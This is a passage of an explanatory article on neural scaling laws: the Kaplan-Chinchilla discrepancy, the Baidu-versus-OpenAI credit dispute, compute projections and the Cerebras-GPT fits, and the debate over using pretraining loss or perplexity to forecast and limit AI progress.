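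Two groups investigated the disagreement in 2024, and *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* summarizes their results. Tomer Porian and colleagues found that they could reproduce Chinchilla's rule even with a constant learning rate, so the learning-rate schedule wasn't the main cause. They identified three others: OpenAI had left the network's output layer out of its compute count, used too long a warmup for small models, and not tuned the optimizer separately for each model size.

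The warmup is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from zero. OpenAI's lasted 3,000 updates, or about 1.6 billion tokens. Under Chinchilla's rule, a model with 10 million parameters needs only 200 million tokens in total, so OpenAI's warmup alone was about eight times longer than the whole run should have been. This favored very small models that could finish the warmup when budgets were small, but it hardly mattered when budgets were large. The best model size therefore seemed to grow faster with compute than it really does.

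Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song pointed to how OpenAI counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues excluded the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, because this gave cleaner curves. One of their small networks, with two layers and a width of 128, had about 390,000 parameters by their formula, but the embedding table added another 6.4 million. For a network with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, the table added only about 5%. Between these two networks, OpenAI's parameter count grows 3,750-fold, while the full count grows only about 230-fold. Leaving out most of the small networks' parameters exaggerates how fast model size should grow. With these corrections, OpenAI's approach gives almost the same answer as DeepMind's.

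In June 2026, Lilian Weng, a former OpenAI researcher, published a review called *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, which discusses parameter counting as the leading explanation. Shortly afterward, Diogo Almeida, who had worked on language models at OpenAI, wrote that the original law was wrong because of a bug. Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧* presented his post as a story about OpenAI misleading the whole industry. The evidence doesn't support that. Almeida admitted he had missed the problem too and asked only for a corrective note on the paper. DeepMind's paper also needed a correction, because one of its three fitting methods had a numerical error. Fixing the error made that method's results agree with those of the other two.

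The mistake still affected how large models were trained. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters but only 300 billion training tokens, fewer than two per parameter. Developers have since used far more tokens per parameter than Chinchilla recommended. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter. Chinchilla's rule minimizes the cost of training, but a company also pays every time someone uses the model, and a smaller model is cheaper to run.

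### Who was first?

The debate over credit resumed in November 2024, after Amodei described his time at Baidu on a podcast. TIME wrote that month that Baidu researchers had demonstrated predictable improvement in 2017, and that OpenAI noticed the same trend and coined the term "scaling laws" in 2020. The South China Morning Post also covered the debate, in an article that Sensi Tech Hub reposted as *Did China's Baidu discover scaling laws before OpenAI?* In 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading, Huxiu's *百度最狠前员工* again credited the idea to Amodei's work at Baidu and the name to OpenAI.

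Greg Diamos makes the strongest claim for Baidu. According to his MWC Barcelona speaker biography, *Greg Diamos*, he "discovered Scaling Laws" at Baidu and wrote the first paper on them two years before OpenAI. The dates are right, but Hestness was the paper's lead author. Baidu's team also showed the pattern in four fields, while OpenAI's first paper covered one, measured how model size should grow with data, and explained how companies could use the curves to plan. OpenAI's paper describes Baidu's work as perhaps the closest earlier work.

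Amodei and Heewoo Jun both worked at Baidu before joining OpenAI. OpenAI's 2020 paper credits Amodei with guiding the project throughout. Jun, a co-author of the 2017 paper, co-wrote OpenAI's late-2020 study extending the laws to images, video and mathematics. Another biography of Diamos, from The Brave Marketer, also credits former colleagues from the lab with building ChatGPT, Claude 2 and other language models. This doesn't prove that OpenAI took the idea from Baidu's paper, but it makes a completely independent discovery hard to believe.

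OpenAI's supporters can answer that a learning curve alone isn't enough to decide what to build. Kaplan and colleagues measured loss directly against compute, tested transformers over a far wider range, and gave a rule for dividing a compute budget. The rule's numbers were wrong, but it gave OpenAI a reason to spend money on scaling, and the company acted on it. *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, a 2026 essay on the theory of scaling, links the laws to GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger than the biggest model in the 2020 study. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has partly credited the company's success to a "religious level of belief" in scaling at a time when others considered the idea heretical.

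"Discovered" is too strong a word for what either Baidu or OpenAI did. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling-law research, traces power laws in data back to Banko and Brill in 2001 and to the Deep Speech 2 paper. People who argue over whether Baidu or OpenAI deserves the credit also tend to leave out Rosenfeld and colleagues, who published a formula relating error to both model size and data before OpenAI did. Their formula included an irreducible error term, and DeepMind later used the same basic form for Chinchilla. OpenAI has the best claim to the compute law. Andrew Ng, who led Baidu's AI group, calls his team's work a precursor to OpenAI's scaling laws, which seems fair for compute but too modest for data.

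## Predictions built on scaling curves: computing needs, Cerebras models and AI forecasts

A year before OpenAI published its compute law, Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019) used the 2017 curves to work out what computers future models would need. They wrote their paper, *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, for PPoPP, a conference on parallel programming. They chose a target error for each of five tasks, partly by asking deep learning experts what products would need, and then used the curves to estimate the scale required to reach it.

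### From a target error to a training run

For word-level language models, the best published loss was 3.37 per word. The target was 2.48, close to Claude Shannon's 1951 estimate of the lowest loss possible on English text, so the loss had to fall by a factor of 1.36. Loss scales with the amount of data to the power −0.066, so reaching the target takes roughly 100 times as much data (1.36^(1/0.066)). The required model size scales with data to the power 0.68, so the model has to be about 23 times as large (100^0.68).

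To turn sizes into computing needs, the team ran existing networks on GPUs and counted the operations and memory traffic in each training step. Operations grew in proportion to the number of parameters. The character model needed 900 operations per parameter for each 150-character sequence, or six per character, which matches the usual rule of six per token for transformers. Memory also grew in proportion to parameters, at about 12 bytes per parameter for language models. To estimate training time, the team calculated how long a chip similar to NVIDIA's V100 would take to do the arithmetic at 80% of its peak speed and to handle the memory traffic at 70% of its bandwidth, then used the longer of the two times.

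| Task | Error at the time | Target | Data | Model | Parameters | Memory | One pass through the data on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word model | 3.37 nats per word | 2.48 | 100 times | 23 times | 23.8 billion | 272 GB | 84 years |
| Character model | 1.30 bits per character | 0.70 | 971 times | 456 times | 146 billion | 1,703 GB | 9,600 years |
| Translation | 28% wrong tokens | 12% | 750 times | 90 times | 18.9 billion | 185 GB | 44 years |
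| Speech recognition | 9.5% wrong characters | 4% | 33 times | 6.6 times | 727 million | 30 GB | 93 days |
| Image classification | 19.4% wrong first guesses | 5% | 81 times | 12 times | 732 million | 34 GB | 84 days |

The speech row's figure of 33 times the data looks like a mistake. With the paper's exponent of −0.291, cutting the error from 9.5% to 4% takes about 20 times the data.

The language targets have a more serious problem. The calculation assumes that the curve stays straight until it reaches the target, but the target is near the estimated floor, where the curve should flatten. If 2.48 were the floor, no amount of data would be enough. The growth factors for language are therefore probably too low for the target accuracy.

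Hestness and his co-authors concluded that recurrent networks need far more memory than image networks, with language models needing 8 to 100 times the memory of existing chips. Their table supports this for the language models but not for recurrent networks in general, since the speech model is also recurrent and needs slightly less memory than the image model. Per parameter, the language models use less memory than the image model (12 bytes against 43). They need so much in total because they have so many parameters, a result of their flat learning curves. Recurrence matters more for memory traffic, because a recurrent network reuses its weights at every step of a sequence. For the weights alone, the word model moves about 1,755 bytes per parameter in each training step, compared with 67 for the image network. The team recommended chips with more memory and larger on-chip caches, and noted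 that chip designers were doing the opposite.

They also worked out how to train the word model in about a week per pass through the data. With a more efficient network design and a more realistic model of the cache, they estimated that one pass would take 4,671 days on one chip. Spreading the data over 1,024 chips would cut this to 6.2 days, but each chip would need about 126 GB of memory, and the V100 had only 32 GB. So they planned for 512 groups of four chips, with the network's layers divided among the chips in each group. A pass would then take 7.2 days on 2,048 chips, using only 14.5% of their peak capacity for useful arithmetic.

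GPT-3 came out the following year, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The closest match in the table is the character model, with 146 billion parameters and 3.4 trillion characters, or around 850 billion tokens at four characters each. By the six-operations rule, one pass over those characters would take about ten times GPT-3's compute. This is good agreement on scale for a calculation based on far smaller models. Baidu wasn't alone in considering models this large, since Google researchers had already said they wanted to train a trillion-parameter model on a trillion words.

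The projection was wrong about the kind of network. Transformers process all the tokens of a training sequence together, so they don't reread their weights for each one, which removed much of the argument for bigger caches. The argument about memory still held because it depends on the number of parameters. Developers did end up splitting both the data and the model across thousands of chips.

The same three researchers had approached training time from another angle in 2018. Ardalani, Hestness and Diamos, in *Have a Larger Cake and Eat it Faster Too*, counted how many updates a network needs before its validation loss comes within 1% of its minimum. Larger networks needed fewer:

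steps ≈ a · D^k₁ / M^k₂ + b

D is the amount of data, M is the model size, and the other letters are fitted constants. Doubling the parameters roughly halved the number of steps, up to a size beyond which there was no further gain. Each step of the larger model takes about twice the arithmetic, so the total stays about the same. But many chips can share the work of one step, while the steps have to happen in order. With enough chips and fast connections between them, the larger model finishes first. The experiments used at most 10% of the available text and speech, so they provide little evidence about training at full scale. In 2020, OpenAI advised training large models and stopping early, based on a similar finding that larger models learn more from each example.

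### Planning models at Cerebras

At Cerebras, Hestness and his colleagues used scaling curves to plan a whole family of language models. Dey, Gosal and colleagues (2023), in *Cerebras-GPT*, with Hestness as last author, released seven models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. They followed DeepMind's Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, so the smallest model trained on 2.2 billion tokens and the largest on 257 billion. The text came from the Pile, a public collection drawn from 22 sources. They fitted this formula to the test loss:

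L(f) = (f / (5.984 × 10^22))^−0.0737 + 0.5066

Here f is the number of operations used for training, and 0.5066 is the irreducible loss, a term missing from the main 2017 fits. Ten times the compute removes about 16% of the loss above that constant. For the largest model, this would lower the total loss from 1.57 to about 1.41. A similar fit to the models with up to 6.7 billion parameters predicted the largest model's loss to within 0.5%, although that model used less than four times the compute of the next largest.

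All seven models had the same ratio of tokens to parameters, so the formula can't predict the loss at other ratios. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) argues that a fit needs a range of ratios to extrapolate reliably. The constant, 0.5, is also hard to take literally. It is far below the estimates for web text (1.7 to 2.0), even allowing for the computer code in the Pile, which is easier to predict.

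Models trained with more compute could outperform compute-optimal models of similar size. The Cerebras model with 2.7 billion parameters averaged 46.2% on seven common-sense tests. A model of almost the same size from Pythia, a public family in which every model trained on about 300 billion tokens, averaged 51.3% with 5.5 times the compute. Dey and colleagues therefore suggest counting the compute needed to use a model as well as to train it. If data grows in proportion to model size, training compute rises with the square of the number of parameters, while the compute per token of use rises only in proportion to that number. By this combined measure, most of the Cerebras models beat Pythia until each had processed roughly 200 billion tokens in use, a total that a popular service can easily exceed.

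The formula only works if someone finds good training settings at every size, which the Baidu team had struggled to do. This is usually difficult because the best learning rate changes as a network gets wider. Maximal update parameterization (μP), a method from Greg Yang and colleagues, adjusts each layer's starting weights, signal strength and learning rate according to its width, so that the same base settings work for narrow and wide networks. Engineers can then tune a small model and reuse its settings on a larger one. According to the blog of EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, Yang's team tried 200 combinations of settings on a model with 40 million parameters and used the best one for a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion. That model performed about as well as the ordinary 13-billion version and used roughly half the compute.

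The gain at Cerebras was smaller. The team tuned a 40-million-parameter model and used its learning rate for five models of up to 2.7 billion parameters. Their losses averaged 0.43% below the Cerebras-GPT curve and varied around that average by only 0.04%, compared with 0.66% for the standard models. The 0.04% must be partly luck, because the same model trained twice with different random seeds varies by about 0.35%. The main benefit of μP here was less tuning, as it gave a lower loss than the standard models at three of the five sizes and a higher loss at two.

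Hestness and his co-authors later extended this approach to other settings. *Power Lines* (2025), which he wrote with Shane Bergsma and four others, covers batch size and weight decay, a small shrinking of the parameters at every update. For a given model and dataset, the best weight decay is proportional to the batch size. Across models and datasets, it follows from a power law in the number of tokens per parameter, so developers can calculate it before a large run. The best batch size grows as a power of the amount of data and doesn't depend on the size of the model. This finding is useful for planning a computer because larger batches let more chips work in parallel. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) builds on this work to study how to divide training data between more steps and bigger batches.

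*Don't be lazy* (2025), also co-written by Hestness, introduces CompleteP, which does for depth what μP does for width. It divides what each layer adds to the signal by the number of layers and adjusts the other settings to match. CompleteP reached the same loss as μP with 11.8% less compute in a 32-layer network, and with 34.4% less in a network with 179 much narrower layers and about the same number of parameters. In both networks, dividing by the square root of the number of layers instead was worse than plain μP. The 179-layer network still had a higher loss than the 32-layer one (2.330 against 2.286), so CompleteP made unusual shapes more efficient to train, but they were still not the best choice.

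Cerebras sells the machines on which these models trained, and the Cerebras-GPT paper is partly an advertisement for them. It describes training on a cluster of 16 Cerebras systems as much easier than on other hardware, but the team didn't run the same job on GPUs to compare. The scaling results are easier to trust because the models and code are public. The hardware does match the advice of 2019, since each processor had 40 GB of on-chip memory, while the reference chip in the Baidu projections had 6 MB of cache. One of the company's largest orders is for running models, not training them. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI agreed in January 2026 to pay over $10 billion for computing capacity through 2028.

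### Forecasting from compute and loss

Forecasters like to use compute because they can estimate it for almost any published model, while intelligence has no agreed unit. In 2022 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues estimated the training compute of more than 100 milestone systems and found that it had doubled about every six months since around 2010. They cite the 2017 Baidu paper to justify using compute as a proxy for progress, but that paper supports them only indirectly, because the law relating compute to performance came from OpenAI's 2020 paper.

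The amount of compute also doesn't reflect improvements in how well developers use it. The Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and co-author of OpenAI's 2020 paper, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026, including those that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 operations to train.

Another group of forecasts starts from loss. In *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, Liu (2024) explains Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu's "Direct Approach", which estimates how long a text must be before a judge can tell a model's writing from a person's. Suppose a model's loss is 0.1 above the irreducible loss. Each token of a human text then gives an ideal judge, on average, 0.1 units of evidence that the model didn't write it, measured as the natural logarithm of the odds. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes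 4.6 units, or 46 tokens. Halving the excess loss doubles that length, but under the Cerebras scaling law, which has an exponent of −0.0737, it takes about 12,000 times as much compute.

Liu estimates that scaling up a GPT model until it wrote human-like science papers would cost about 200 years of global GDP. This is at most an upper limit on the cost of doing useful science, because fooling an ideal judge over the length of a paper is much harder. By 2026, models were solving open problems in mathematics for a tiny fraction of that amount.

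Hestness's own projections are more limited. The 2019 paper estimates what it would take to reach a given accuracy, but not when that would happen, and neither that paper nor *Cerebras-GPT* discusses when AI might match human abilities in general. The closest thing to a statement on risk is the Cerebras team's warning that they had not tested their models for factual accuracy or toxic output, and that users should do more safety testing. Technical papers like these aren't a good guide to his views on timelines or larger dangers.

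### Does a lower loss mean a more capable model?

The Cerebras-GPT results show why it is hard to predict a model's abilities from its loss. HellaSwag is a test in which a model picks the most sensible of four endings to a passage, so guessing scores 25%. From the 111-million-parameter model to the 590-million-parameter model, the loss fell from 2.61 to 2.18, but the HellaSwag score rose only from 26.8% to 29.1%. From 590 million to 13 billion parameters, the loss fell by another 0.61 and the score reached 51.3%. Someone who had only the three smallest models could have predicted the larger models' losses fairly well, but would have had little reason to expect the jump in the score.

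Lower loss doesn't guarantee more right answers, even on the same questions. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows this mathematically for perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. For example, a model that answers two-option questions correctly 80% of the time, and always gives its choice a probability of 60%, has a loss of 0.59. A model that is right 85% of the time but always gives its choice 99% has a higher loss, 0.70, because whenever it is wrong it has given the right answer a probability of only 1%.

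A model can improve as scaling laws predict without being commercially valuable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued even though its technical improvements were in line with those laws.

This gap became a policy question in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a shared measure of progress for AI developers. He published the company's loss figures going back to GPT-3.5, measured on internal code that OpenAI keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematical problems when it reached about 0.76. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't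 know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, that they won't cross until they can better understand and monitor AI behavior.

The figures also show how misleading a trend over time can be. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post from the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken almost three years at the old rate but takes less than five months at the new one. To get dates from a scaling law, a forecaster must also predict how fast data, model size and compute will grow and how much methods will improve.

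Jared Kaplan, lead author of OpenAI's 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool" for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training. His main objection to using loss as a limit is that it doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning, a later stage that teaches a model to solve problems by rewarding good answers.

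His examples are persuasive, and are listed in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but a lower score (137 against 149). Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan adds that developers can shift the measured loss by changing their training methods and the test format, and that a limit on loss alone would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

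Comparing loss curves between companies also has practical problems. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Measuring loss per character, as the Baidu team did for some models in 2017, would fix this. Even then, outsiders could compare how fast the curves fall but not how high they are, because each company tests on its own private code.

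Perplexity may still be a better measure than compute, since it reflects improvements in training methods as well as bigger computers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for one of several measures. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much it leaves out, using reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a general capability index rose 52% as fast as the best scores among all such models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the estimate would hold under a cap, because developers would then put all their effort into methods the cap doesn't cover.
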